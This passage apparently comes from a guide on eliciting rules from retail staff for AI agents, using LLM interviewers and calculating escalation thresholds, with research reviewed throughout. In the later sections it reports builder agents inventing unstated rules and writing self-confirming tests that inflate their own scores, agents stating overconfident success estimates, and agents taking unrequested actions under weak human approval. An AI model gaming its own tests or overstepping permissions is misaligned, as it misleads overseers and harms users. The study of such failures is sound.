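Kovalerchuk and Fegley wrote several decision rules themselves and counted how often these disagreed. They did not measure a reduction in hallucination, despite the paper's title. With five factors, their strictest rule accepts one case in 32 and their most lenient accepts 15. A language model that guessed the strict rule when the team used the lenient one would miss 14 of the 15 acceptable projects. This shows how large the error from a wrong guess could be, but not how often language models guess wrong. Kovalerchuk and Fegley call their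 case studies proof of concept and acknowledge that they have no large controlled study. The breast X-ray work remains the better evidence that an expert can get through such questions in reasonable time. They describe its one-hour session, with a cooperative expert and a well-prepared facilitator, as a realistic optimum.

### Questions that separate candidate models

Sometimes the elicitor has a nearly complete record and only a few doubts. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, treat each doubt as a condition that may or may not belong to an action. With n doubts there are 2^n candidate action models, and a good question is one whose answer depends on which candidate is correct.

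In one example, a person who is used to an older robot starts working with a new one, which may topple over unless it lowers its torso and tucks in its arm before moving. The robot's software has to find out which of these preconditions the person knows about. It could describe a robot in room A with its torso already lowered and no way to tuck in its arm, and ask whether it can get to room B. A "no" can only mean that the person thinks the arm must be tucked in, because the torso is already lowered. If the person knows that the robot can tuck in its arm, they would answer "yes" either way, so the software has to propose a plan that consists only of moving and ask whether it would work.

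An elicitor can write questions for the returns desk in the same way. Suppose the record for store credit doesn't show whether the customer needs an account or whether someone must inspect the item first. The elicitor asks, "A customer with an account has sent back a lamp, and nobody has looked at it yet. Would you issue the credit?" If the clerk says no, the missing inspection is the likely reason. If the question had left both conditions open, the elicitor wouldn't know which one explained a "no".

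This takes about one question for each doubt. Grover and colleagues also merged some questions by asking for a whole plan, since "lower the torso, tuck in the arm, then move" reveals both preconditions at once. But merging saved few questions. With ten doubts, and therefore 1,024 candidate models, their program still needed more than nine questions on average. Yes/no questions alone would take at least ten in the worst case, so the advantage over asking about each doubt in turn is mostly that each question describes a concrete situation. The tests used standard planning models in place of people, and assumed that the human always finds the best plan and holds one of the candidate models.

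*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes a program that questions an agent instead of a person. The program looks for a plan for which two candidate models predict different outcomes, and asks the agent what would happen. In one example, it asks a delivery agent what would happen if it loaded the same package into the same truck twice. The agent replies that it could carry out only the first step, after which the package would be in the truck. This rules out any model in which the second loading succeeds. Grover and colleagues think that such detailed answers could easily overwhelm a person.

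The retailer can use this approach on its payment system without taking any of the clerk's time. An engineer refunds the same order twice in the test environment. If the second refund fails, "no earlier refund" is a precondition, and if it goes through, the rule is a permission condition.

A program can also work out whether a question is worth asking. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that estimates the cost of each way to carry out a task, combines it with the expert's earlier advice, and turns the scores into probabilities. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the options look equally good. Three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while options with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent have 0.57. The planner consults the expert only when the entropy is above a set threshold.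 Das and colleagues report better and faster plans than when the expert gave all her advice beforehand.

The planner treats advice as a soft preference because the expert may be wrong. That would suit a clerk's view on whether to offer a replacement before a refund. It would be dangerous for permission conditions, because the planner could override a clerk's "never" if its own estimates favored the forbidden action. It also wouldn't ask the clerk a question when it had high confidence in a wrong estimate.

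### When the clerk gets one answer wrong

All these methods save questions by drawing conclusions from each answer, so a wrong answer does more damage than in a long questionnaire. Suppose the clerk with the £40 limit is serving a customer during the interview, mishears the question about £25, and says no because she thinks the item still works. Her other answers are right.

| Question | Price of the broken item | May the customer keep it? | Limits still possible |
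|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | No | £1 to £49 |
| 2 | £25 | No (wrong) | £1 to £24 |
| 3 | £13 | Yes | £13 to £24 |
| 4 | £19 | Yes | £19 to £24 |
| 5 | £22 | Yes | £22 to £24 |
| 6 | £23 | Yes | £23 to £24 |
| 7 | £24 | Yes | £24 |

The limit comes out at £24, so the agent would make customers post back broken items costing £25 to £40 that the clerk would have let them keep. Her seven answers don't contradict one another. The five yeses in a row are slightly suspicious, but a clerk whose limit really was £24 would have given the same answers.

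The elicitor can catch the mistake by repeating two questions, the one at £24, the highest price that got a "yes", and the one at £25, the lowest that got a "no". The result depends only on these two answers, and if exactly one answer was wrong, it must be one of them. After a wrong "no" at £25, every later question is about a price below the clerk's real limit, so she truthfully says yes each time and £25 remains the lowest "no". Likewise, after a wrong "yes" at £24, she truthfully says no to every later question and £24 remains the highest "yes".

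Near the end of the session, the elicitor therefore asks, "A £25 set of plates arrives smashed. Would you let the customer keep it?" The clerk says yes. When the elicitor mentions her earlier answer, the clerk explains the misunderstanding. The elicitor continues the search between £25 and £49 and finds the £40 limit after four more questions. The whole process takes 13 questions, including the two repeated ones. The new wording and the delay matter because a clerk who recognises the question may repeat her first answer to seem consistent.

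Such slips could be common. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all seven would be right only 48 per cent of the time. But many of the errors would probably do little harm, because people are least sure near their real limit. A wrong answer about £41 would have moved the result by only £1, while the slip at £25 moved it by £16.

A mistake can spread further in a monotone rule. If the grant expert was wrong to reject the project with a poor fit, up to 55 other cases inferred from that answer could be wrong too. Kovalerchuk and Fegley describe the finished rule as validated for internal consistency by monotonicity, but this is weak evidence that the answers were right, because the method asks only about cases that are still open, so any set of answers produces a consistent rule. Repeating the borderline questions would expose a single error here too. This takes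 two questions if only the price matters, but all 20 if the clerk wants a check at three or more signs. Selezneva and Liu study how to learn a monotone rule when at most one answer may be wrong, but a tired clerk could easily give two or three wrong answers.

### Rules that are not monotone, and missing facts

The list of five warning signs is also wrong to treat an opened box as a bad sign in every case. It is a bad sign when a customer has changed her mind. But when she claims that a kettle doesn't work, a clerk would expect an opened box, and a sealed one is suspicious because nobody can have tested the kettle. The rule is therefore not monotone, and the elicitor would draw false conclusions even if every answer were right.

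Kovalerchuk and colleagues first ask the expert to confirm that the rule is monotone. If it isn't, she has to reformulate the factors, and if that fails, they advise against using the method. Here, replacing "the box has been opened" with "the state of the box doesn't fit the reason for the return" is enough. A clerk won't know what "monotone" means, but the elicitor can ask about each sign, "Would this ever make you less worried?"

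The "asks first" tier is not monotone either. Adding warning signs can move a case from "acts alone" to "asks first", and adding more can move it to "never". Kovalerchuk and colleagues show that two nested monotone rules can describe a middle band like this. The elicitor finds the cases where the agent may not act alone and the cases where it must never act, and subtracts the second set from the first.

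The hardest problem to detect is an omission from the list of facts that the questions cover. In the X-ray work, the extracted rules matched the radiologist's diagnoses in 18 of 30 cases. The other 12 depended on features outside the 11 that the questions covered, so more questions about those 11 could not have helped. The NASA question templates have the same limitation.

The elicitor should therefore accept "it depends" as an answer and ask what it depends on. Kovalerchuk and Fegley describe experts who disagree about a case until they realise that its description is incomplete, then agree once another factor is added. Repeating questions can also reveal a missing factor. If the clerk lets a customer keep £25 plates but wants a £25 kettle back, and gives the same answers a week later, neither answer is a slip. She may explain that a broken kettle could give someone an electric shock. The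 elicitor then has to add a new fact, "unsafe to keep", to the vocabulary and ask again about any earlier case in which the clerk might have had an electrical item in mind.

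## Using a language model as the interviewer

When a clerk answers "it depends", a human elicitor can ask what it depends on. A program that finds a price limit by repeatedly halving a range can't, because it works from a fixed list of facts that doesn't include "unsafe to keep". A language model can write a new question in response to any answer, and it can interview night-shift staff as easily as head-office staff. The main doubts are whether it asks about the right things and whether the rules it writes down accurately reflect the clerk's views.

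### The interview loop

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues built an interviewer that describes a company's data table by questioning employees about it. It starts with the table's name, its column names and the company's organisation chart. It asks an employee a question and uses the reply to rewrite its description of the table. It then scores the new description from 0 to 10, explains the score and suggests what to add. The description, this critique and the conversation so far go into the prompt for the next question.

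After each reply, the interviewer also decides whether to continue with the same employee. It starts with junior staff to save their managers' time. If an employee says someone else knows more, the interviewer moves that person to the front of the queue. The process ends when the mark reaches a set minimum.

The marking instructions are strict. A description earns about 5 if it covers the meaning and data type of nearly every column, and 8 only if it adds unwritten knowledge, such as which columns are useful together. It loses marks for guesses. The same loop could fill in the retailer's record for sending a replacement:

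| Part of the loop | Describing a data table | Describing "send a replacement" |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what is known | The names of the table and its columns | What the written policy supplies: faulty items only, within 30 days |
| Search for gaps | Columns without a meaning or data type | Nothing yet about effects or resources |
| Next question | A question about one of those columns | "When you send a new kettle, what happens to the broken one?" |
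| Draft | A new description of the table | A courier collects it first, except from regulars, who get the new one straight away |
| Self-critique | A mark, reasons and suggestions | "Regulars" has no definition, so ask about the last customer who counted as one |
| Stopping rule | The mark reaches the minimum | The clerk has confirmed every entry or said that she doesn't know |

Zuin and colleagues tested their interviewer on simulated employees, who were also language models. They ran 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 staff, in which one employee knew everything about the table and others knew parts of it. The final description mentioned every column in 94.9 per cent of runs, but this was easy to achieve because the interviewer had the column names from the start. More usefully, the interviewer could piece the description together from people who each knew a little. In the largest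 companies it reached the fully informed employee in only 14 per cent of runs, and across all the simulations, whether it reached that person had almost no relation to how faithful the description was.

The results are less encouraging about the stopping rule. The interviewer gave its final descriptions an average mark of 7.43. When Zuin and colleagues had the same model mark them again with the true description in view, the average fell to 6.75. The two sets of marks ranked the descriptions similarly, so the self-critique can be used to compare drafts, but its marks are too high to determine when to stop. It also can't deduct marks for a subject that never came up. The rule in the last row of the table relies less on the model's judgement, because ordinary software can count unconfirmed entries.

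### How much models draw out of a business user

A stronger test measures how much of a known list of requirements the interviewer obtains. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that build AI agents for businesses. Each model questioned a business user, explored the company's data, wrote an agent and submitted it for testing on new cases. The seven tasks included checking supplier invoices, reviewing contracts and serving airline customers.

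Another language model played the business user, with access to the policy documents and the criteria for success. It described the task broadly and revealed details only when asked. For each task, Srivastava and colleagues listed the points the builder needed to draw out. In the invoice task, for example, several kinds of error were missing from the sample data, so the builder could learn about them only by asking.

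| Who asked the questions | Share of the required points drawn out |
|---|---|
| Human participants | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 65% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 59% |

The human average of 83 per cent is less reliable than the other figures. It covers only 13 attempts, because one transcript was corrupted, and individual results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. Each task had two participants, each with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant, so the average does not measure how well people do without AI. They also questioned the simulated user, so it does not measure how well a person would interview a real clerk.

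The human participants may have done better partly because they kept going back to the user while they were building, taking a median of more than 20 turns, whereas the models tended to ask their questions first and then build. Trying to write a rule often reveals that something is missing from it. But asking more questions did not always draw out more information. On the invoice task, one participant took 26 turns and the other took five, and both drew out 92 per cent of the points.

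Builders that drew out a larger share of the points also tended to produce better agents, mostly because strong models are better at both interviewing and building. Comparing builds of the same task, Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the share of points drawn out and the agent's score. Among models of similar strength, the correlation was 0.29 for strong models, −0.15 for medium ones and −0.12 for weak ones. The overall correlation therefore doesn't show that an extra question improves an agent.

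A more informative comparison changed only how the builder got its information. Srivastava and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the full specification in writing instead of having them interview a user. Scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 percentage points. The study did not test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds, but they are in the direction one would expect if the interviews had missed important information. Even with the full specification, Opus 5 scored only 62.5 per cent on a measure that takes the worst of three builds for each test case, so a retailer with a perfect specification would still have to check that the agent follows it.

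In the contract task, both human participants drew out every required point, but their agents scored only 0.43 and 0.66 out of 1. Srivastava and colleagues later had a model check whether the "correct" answers followed from the policy documents, and it found that only 28 of 50 did. The model may have misjudged some of them, but other answers probably depended on rules that weren't in the policy, so the user didn't have them and no interviewer could have obtained them.

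### Why models stop asking

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent benchmark, gave builders much more to read. They had to build a customer-service agent from a company's handbooks, e-mails, spreadsheets and call recordings. In some versions, 20 to 25 requirements were missing from these records and only a simulated client knew them. The builders asked the client at most four questions.

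Builds whose builders asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and those whose builders asked four or more scored 0.50. Shi and colleagues did not control which builders asked questions, so better builders or easier tasks may account for some of the difference. The individual cases are more persuasive. One builder wrote its questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched the records three times for a memo about a minimum funding level, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task" and submitted its agent, although the client would have supplied the $2,500 figure if asked. A third stopped with 6.6 of its eight hours left and nineteen requirements it had not asked about.

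Shi and colleagues observed that every question the builders asked followed from a visible conflict, such as two records that disagreed or a reference to a missing document. This is a serious weakness in an interviewer, because an unwritten rule usually creates no visible conflict. For example, the retailer's documents don't mention tags, so nothing in them contradicts the clerk's refusal to refund a coat with a reattached tag. A model that asks questions only when it finds a contradiction would never ask about the condition of the goods.

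In *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the models had a different reason not to ask, which was that they didn't need the answer yet. The paper tested eight models as personal assistants to 20 invented people, who had 284 standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. While the user was present, the assistant handled everyday tasks and could ask about such rules. Later, when the user was away, it had to act on a request where one of the rules mattered, such as an invitation to a crowded party.

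Without extra information or instructions, the assistants acted correctly on 15.0 to 23.7 per cent of the later requests. When told the relevant rule, they acted correctly on 82.5 to 96.7 per cent, so the requests themselves were not too hard. Instructing the assistants to ask one question about a lasting rule in every session helped little. Seven of the eight models complied, but only about 6 to 10 per cent of their questions uncovered a hidden rule. When the models did learn a rule, they applied it 70 to 87 per cent of the time.

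The test is somewhat unfair to the assistants because an everyday task reveals little about which of a person's many preferences will matter later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results partly reflect each model's assumptions about what is worth asking. An interviewer at the returns desk has an easier job because the action record specifies what to ask about. Telling a model to ask more questions probably won't be enough, but giving it a list of rows to fill might be.

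The result also matters after launch. Suppose a supervisor approves a £600 refund for a customer whose sofa arrived in the wrong colour. The agent could ask whether she would approve every such refund and so learn a rule for next time, though the returns manager would still have to permit the rule. The agent probably won't ask unless somebody designs it to.

### Rules that the practitioner never stated

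A model can fill a gap without asking anyone, which is more dangerous than leaving it empty because nobody can see that anything is missing. One builder in Shi and colleagues' benchmark could not find a presentation that the company's records cited, so it made up the rule, wrote a test that assumed the rule was right, and adjusted its agent until the test passed.

The builders in AppSci-Bench also wrote their own tests, which were mostly too easy. Of 132 builds, 86 (65 per cent) reached a near-perfect score on them, 26 at the first attempt. The median test set had only seven or eight cases. For the Claude Opus 4.8 builds that left room for improvement, the builder's own score rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on the benchmark's hidden cases rose by 3.2. The builder's tests indicated the direction of a change better than its size, since the two scores moved the same way in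 ten of the eleven rounds in which both changed. Srivastava and colleagues detected no overall benefit from having builders test and improve their agents this way, though with three builds per setting they could have missed a moderate one.

While building a banking agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly assumed that the agent could not look up customers by e-mail address, although the bank's system had a tool for this. GPT-5.5 wrote a test that rewarded the agent for demanding a customer number, then programmed the agent to refuse anyone who gave only an e-mail address. The agent's score on GPT-5.5's own tests rose from 0.785 to 1.0, but it succeeded in only 5 of 97 hidden cases. The wrong assumption does not explain all of these failures, but GPT-5.5's tests could not have exposed it because they were based on the same assumption.

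An interviewer that checks its own notes can also repeat a mistake instead of catching it. If a language model misrecords the 30 days as running from the order, its summary, critique and test cases will all agree with that. Only the clerk would notice, and she may miss it too if the summary is well written. The outsiders in the 1990 comparison of elicitation techniques could write plausible entries, and a language model has been trained on far more returns policies than they had read.

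Leading questions make this worse because people agree too readily, as they do in teach-back. This kind of error doesn't show up in the share of points drawn out, since a simulated user that has the policy can correct the question. It is safer to ask "A parcel ordered on the 1st arrives on the 9th. What is the last day she can return it?", because the clerk can't answer by agreeing.

Models can also be too quick to accept an instruction to leave something out. Srivastava and colleagues had some simulated users put scripted pressure on the builder. When the user objected to a design without giving a reason, the builder kept to its position in five of seven cases. When the user dismissed testing, it gave in in all six. These numbers are small, and each task was run only once. A clerk who says "skip that one, it never happens" applies similar pressure, and a persistent human elicitor would ask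 what she would do if it did happen.

### Simulated users and real practitioners

All of these benchmarks test the interviewer on simulated people, who are easier to interview because they can readily state what they know. The client in Shi and colleagues' benchmark has a list of written facts and can state each one when asked. The surgeons who taught colonoscopies on film could not do that. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026), which presents a method for specifying agents and a trial of it at a bank, describes experts who reply "I just see the pattern" when asked how they know the cause of a problem. Claude Opus 5's 65 per cent is therefore a share of what a user could readily say, and the interviewer would also miss whatever a real practitioner couldn't put into words.

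Real people may be easier to interview in one respect, because they volunteer information. A clerk asked about gift receipts will probably also mention a customer who brought back someone else's toaster. A simulated user that reveals details only on request never does this. Shi and colleagues also point out that their simulated client never changes its mind and has no coworker who disagrees with it, which leaves out much of the work described in earlier sections.

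The 2026 paper on the BC Protocol, by Zou and Xu, involved only two real people, and no model conducted the interviews. Zou questioned Xu, an expert on fiction, in recorded conversations meant to produce training data for language models. They compared 20 pieces of reasoning from these conversations with 20 that Xu wrote alone. Three language models rated the pieces without being told the source of each. The pieces from conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning was, and the written pieces averaged 1.30. The written pieces contained more information for their length. Differences in the completeness of the reasoning and the number of what-if considerations were not statistically significant.

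The large difference in naturalness is not surprising, because a conversation sounds more like someone thinking than an essay does. Nobody checked whether the conversations brought out rules that the essays lacked, which is what the retailer would want to know. Zou and Xu think that choosing the right questioner improves the results more than refining the procedure does. If they're right, an automated interviewer's ability to ask every clerk the same questions in the same way is less of an advantage than it seems. Their experiment had only one pair of people, so it can't settle the point.

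Zuin and colleagues report that they are introducing their interviewer at Kunumi, where they work, to question real employees. They say preliminary results indicate better documentation, but they give no figures.

### An interviewer for the returns desk

The main reason to use a model anyway is cost. Analyzing a single colonoscopy procedure took about 30 hours of human work. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, an entire build by Claude Opus 5, including all its reading and programming, cost $42 on average. A model is cheap enough for the retailer to interview every clerk in every branch, with the clerks' time as the main expense. A model also doesn't get bored at the fortieth interview. But it can still stop too early, as the builder did with most of its time left, so other software has to decide when the interview is over.

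The retailer could divide the work between ordinary software and the model. The software keeps the action record, chooses the next empty row and asks the closed questions in fixed wording, so that answers from different branches are comparable. When an answer is vague or surprising, the model takes over and asks about concrete cases. It doesn't show the clerk a draft until she has answered in her own words. The software ends the session when the clerk has dealt with every row and answered a final open question about when she would still refuse. If she runs out of time, the empty rows stay visibly empty.

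The model has to attach the clerk's exact words to every entry, to keep out invented rules. Srivastava and colleagues used this safeguard when they had a model extract rules from policy documents, and they checked the quotation for each rule against the source. At the returns desk, a simple text search can confirm that the clerk said the quoted words, but someone still has to judge whether the rule follows from them. For example, the record for replacements might read "customers with five or more orders get the new item before returning the old one", with the quotation "regulars get the new one straight away". The quotation is real, but the clerk never mentioned five orders. The elicitor removes the number and asks her about the last customer she treated as a regular, and she describes a neighbour of the shop who had ordered twice.

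Before relying on this set-up, the retailer can try it on one action. A model interviews two clerks about replacements, a person interviews two others from the same branches, and all four then mark what is wrong or missing in both records. Four clerks are too few for a general conclusion, but probably enough to show whether the model is writing down rules that none of them recognise.

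## Setting the escalation rules

The returns manager has not yet approved the escalation rows of the refund record. The clerk's fallback is to offer store credit at closing time, which won't help a customer who writes at eleven at night about a £600 sofa. To complete these rows, the elicitor has to find out when staff currently hand over a decision, how long they wait and what they do in the meantime. The manager also has to work out which hand-overs are worthwhile, which a clerk can't tell her.

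### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule has six parts: the trigger, the recipient, the information passed on, a time limit, what the agent does while it waits, and what it does if nobody answers in time. A clerk who is asked when the agent should escalate will probably say "when it isn't sure", which gives a programmer nothing to check. As in the Critical Decision Method, the questions therefore go back over a real case. Suppose the clerk last called her supervisor about a £350 camera:

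| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "When did you last call your supervisor, and what made you?" | The order was for a camera and a lens, and only the camera came back |
| Recipient | "Whom did you call, and who would have been next?" | The supervisor on duty, then the one at the nearest branch |
| Information | To the supervisor: "What did you have to ask before you could decide?" | The price of the lens alone, and whether the customer was keeping it |
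| Time limit | "How long did the customer wait, and how long was too long?" | Ten minutes; after twenty, people get angry |
| Meanwhile | "What did you do while you waited?" | Kept the camera behind the counter and served someone else |
| No answer | "When did you last get no answer, and what did you do?" | In December; she took the item, gave a receipt and phoned the customer the next day |

The last answer suits the agent better than store credit does, because it commits the company to nothing and also works online.

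A clerk can only remember the hand-overs that happened, so the elicitor should also ask the supervisor, "Which case reached you too late?" and "Which call last week was unnecessary?" The answers show which triggers are missing and which aren't needed.

Repeated attempts also need a limit. Arora and colleagues point out that whether to let an agent keep trying is a requirements decision, and that failing to specify this often causes runaway behaviour. The clerk can say how many times she tries a failed card refund before she calls someone.

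### Choosing the triggers

The refund amount is the easiest trigger for software to check and for customers to get around. The refund record already totals refunds per order, so a customer can't stay under the limit by splitting one return into two. The elicitor should still ask whether any customers have spread purchases over several orders to do so.

Irreversibility matters for actions without a price, such as a promise in an e-mail. Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on the time. If the payment provider sends each day's refunds in a batch at midnight, staff can stop a £150 refund until then, and a supervisor could check it that evening without making the customer wait. An engineer can answer "Until when can you still stop it?"

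Questions about missing information and questions about conflicting information should go to different people. If the customer hasn't said which of two kettles is broken, the agent should ask the customer. If she says that a parcel never came and the courier says that it did, asking her again won't help, and a supervisor has to decide whom to believe. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. The agent asked the user when the second number was high. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, this method scored on average 73 per cent higher than a single confidence figure on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions.

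Unfamiliar cases are hard to define directly, but the retailer can define them as whatever the rules don't cover. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software gate that first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then passes whatever a rule allows, and sends everything else to a person. The paper warns that the result depends on how finely the rules sort actions. A case can also look familiar when it isn't, like the coat with the reattached tag, so the elicitor also needs some triggers for unusual patterns. For example, she can count how many past requests were the second refund to one address within a week and how many were the third. If flagging the second would catch 100 requests a day and flagging the third only ten, she shows the supervisor a sample of each and asks which ones he would have wanted to see.

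### The agent's own confidence

The agent could also estimate how likely it is to be right and escalate whenever the estimate is low. Nobody would then have to foresee the difficult cases. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this idea on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model inspected the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

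| Model | Average stated chance of success | Tasks actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 61% | 27% |

The figures were too high and barely separated good solutions from bad ones, so setting a higher limit would not be enough to correct the problem. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher figure 51 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model; chance would give 50. Asking during the work was no better for triggering a hand-over. Two of the models usually grew less confident as they went on, but by about as much when they were succeeding as when they were failing.

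Telling the second agent to look for faults before giving its estimate helped somewhat, cutting the share of failed solutions that it rated at 70 per cent or more from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered all the estimates about equally, so it didn't make failures easier to spot. Refunds are easier than these tasks, and newer models may judge themselves better, but the retailer would have to measure how well its agent judges itself on the requests it actually receives.

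Models also differ in how much uncertainty they accept before escalating. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. They then calculated the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, although both belong to the same OpenAI family. A retailer that switched from one to the other could greatly change its supervisors' workload without changing its escalation rules.

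Without the accuracy statement, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and type of case. Averaging across types of case can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to the true 78, but for particular types of case it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

Telling the model how to weigh wrong answers against escalations helped, mostly when it also reasoned at length. When GPT-5-mini was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating and was given more time to reason, it made the better choice by that weighting in 87.1 per cent of cases, up from 64.7. But the prompt still included the accuracy figure, so the experiment shows only that models can use a known error rate, which is easier than estimating one.

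Training can improve the estimate itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict whether its attempts would succeed. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, training raised the chance that the agent gave a higher estimate to a step from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt, from about 50 per cent to between 68 and 85 per cent. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments. Live tests showed that the agent had mainly learned to recognise hard tasks and was much less able to tell whether a particular attempt was going wrong.

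The retailer can therefore add a hand-over when the agent's confidence is low, but shouldn't cancel one because the agent is confident. An agent that says it is 99 per cent sure about a £600 refund still has to ask. A sample of the agent's decisions that staff have checked is better evidence of its error rate than anything the agent says about itself.

### Calculating the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *r* the cost of one review. If nobody reviews the decision, the expected loss is *pL*. If someone does, the company pays *r* and still loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average through errors that the reviewer misses. A review is worth its cost when

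*pL* > *r* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose the agent is wrong about 4 per cent of refunds, the supervisor catches 75 per cent of the errors, and a review costs £6, counting her time, the work it interrupts and the customer's wait. If a wrong refund loses the full amount, the limit is £6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = £200, the same as the retailer's existing limit. The other rows change one or both percentages:

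| Situation | Error probability | Errors caught | Refund above which a review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 4% | 75% | £200 |
| Agent makes half as many errors | 2% | 75% | £400 |
| Reviewer approves by habit | 4% | 25% | £600 |
| Names on card and order differ | 20% | 75% | £40 |

The last row shows that one limit isn't enough, because any trigger that identifies a riskier group of requests lowers the limit for that group. The formula also shows that little was at stake when clerks paid £205 refunds without asking, since reviewing one saves £6.15 on average and costs £6.

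DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a similar rule for confidence, under which the agent escalates when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. For a £200 refund and a £6 review, the threshold is 1 − 6/200, or 97 per cent. Their rule assumes that escalating always prevents the error. If the supervisor catches only three errors in four, the threshold falls to 96 per cent.

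That share is easy to forget because people tend to think of escalation as a response to risk. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show that two situations with the same risk of failure can call for opposite decisions if a hand-over would rescue only one of them. In simulated household tasks where the agent was likely to fail, the best choice was to hand over in 46 per cent of cases and to give up in another 48 per cent, where a hand-over would also have failed. They trained one controller to predict failure and another to predict whether a hand-over would help. On 300 new tasks, the second controller handed over less often (35 per cent of cases against 48) and more of its tasks succeeded (45 per cent against 37). The recipient was a stronger language model, so the percentages don't measure how often supervisors would help, but the reasoning applies to them too.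 For example, a supervisor looking at a screen can't see a reattached tag any better than the agent can, so that case should go to the warehouse worker who has the coat.

Practitioners can supply some of these numbers. The supervisor knows how long a review takes, and the returns manager knows what a wrong refund costs once the item is back in stock. Neither knows how often the agent will be wrong. If the retailer checks 100 of the agent's decisions and finds four errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent, which would put the limit anywhere from £80 to £800. The retailer should start with the lower of the limits it is considering and raise it as it checks more decisions.

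The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If she wrongly blocks 1 per cent of correct refunds and each mistake costs £50 in lost business, the limit rises to about £216. The formula doesn't apply to hard constraints, such as the rule that the agent may not pay more than £1,000 however accurate it becomes.

### Checking that someone has time to answer

Triggers that are each worthwhile may together produce more requests than the staff can handle. If the retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day and the agent escalates 8 per cent of them, people have to review 160. At five minutes each, that takes more than 13 hours. Two people could do it if they did nothing else. But a supervisor who can spare only fifteen minutes an hour gets through 24 reviews in an eight-hour shift, so the retailer would need seven such supervisors.

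Requests also arrive unevenly. Two full-time reviewers can handle 24 an hour, so if 30 arrive in one hour, six are still waiting when the next hour's requests come in. The elicitor should ask how many requests arrived in the busiest hour of the past year, as well as the hourly average.

If the staff can manage only 72 reviews a day, they save the most by ranking the requests by *p* × *c* × *L* and reviewing the top 72. This effectively raises the price of a review from £6 to whatever the 73rd review would have saved. The manager then has to decide whether the agent pays the other 88 or makes those customers wait, and may conclude that hiring someone is cheaper. She can also shorten each review. If the supervisor spends two of her five minutes looking up the price of a lens, the agent could include it in the request, and all 160 reviews would then take eight hours.

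### Approval by habit

The calculation assumed that the supervisor catches three errors in four, but that share is likely to fall as requests increase. With an error rate of 4 per cent, she sees 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she could approve everything unread and be right 96 per cent of the time. People who hear many false alarms stop reacting to alarms. Hospital staff and plant operators call this alarm fatigue, and writers on AI agents usually call it approval fatigue.

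*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its consequences, so the user could not have made an informed choice. Some reports fall into both groups. Because all 290 reports involve damage, they can't show how often approval fails.

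*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to the retailer's situation because its 113 participants worked outside the software industry. In the experiment, each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second saw only those a model had flagged. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

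| Group | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Approved flagged actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 67% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

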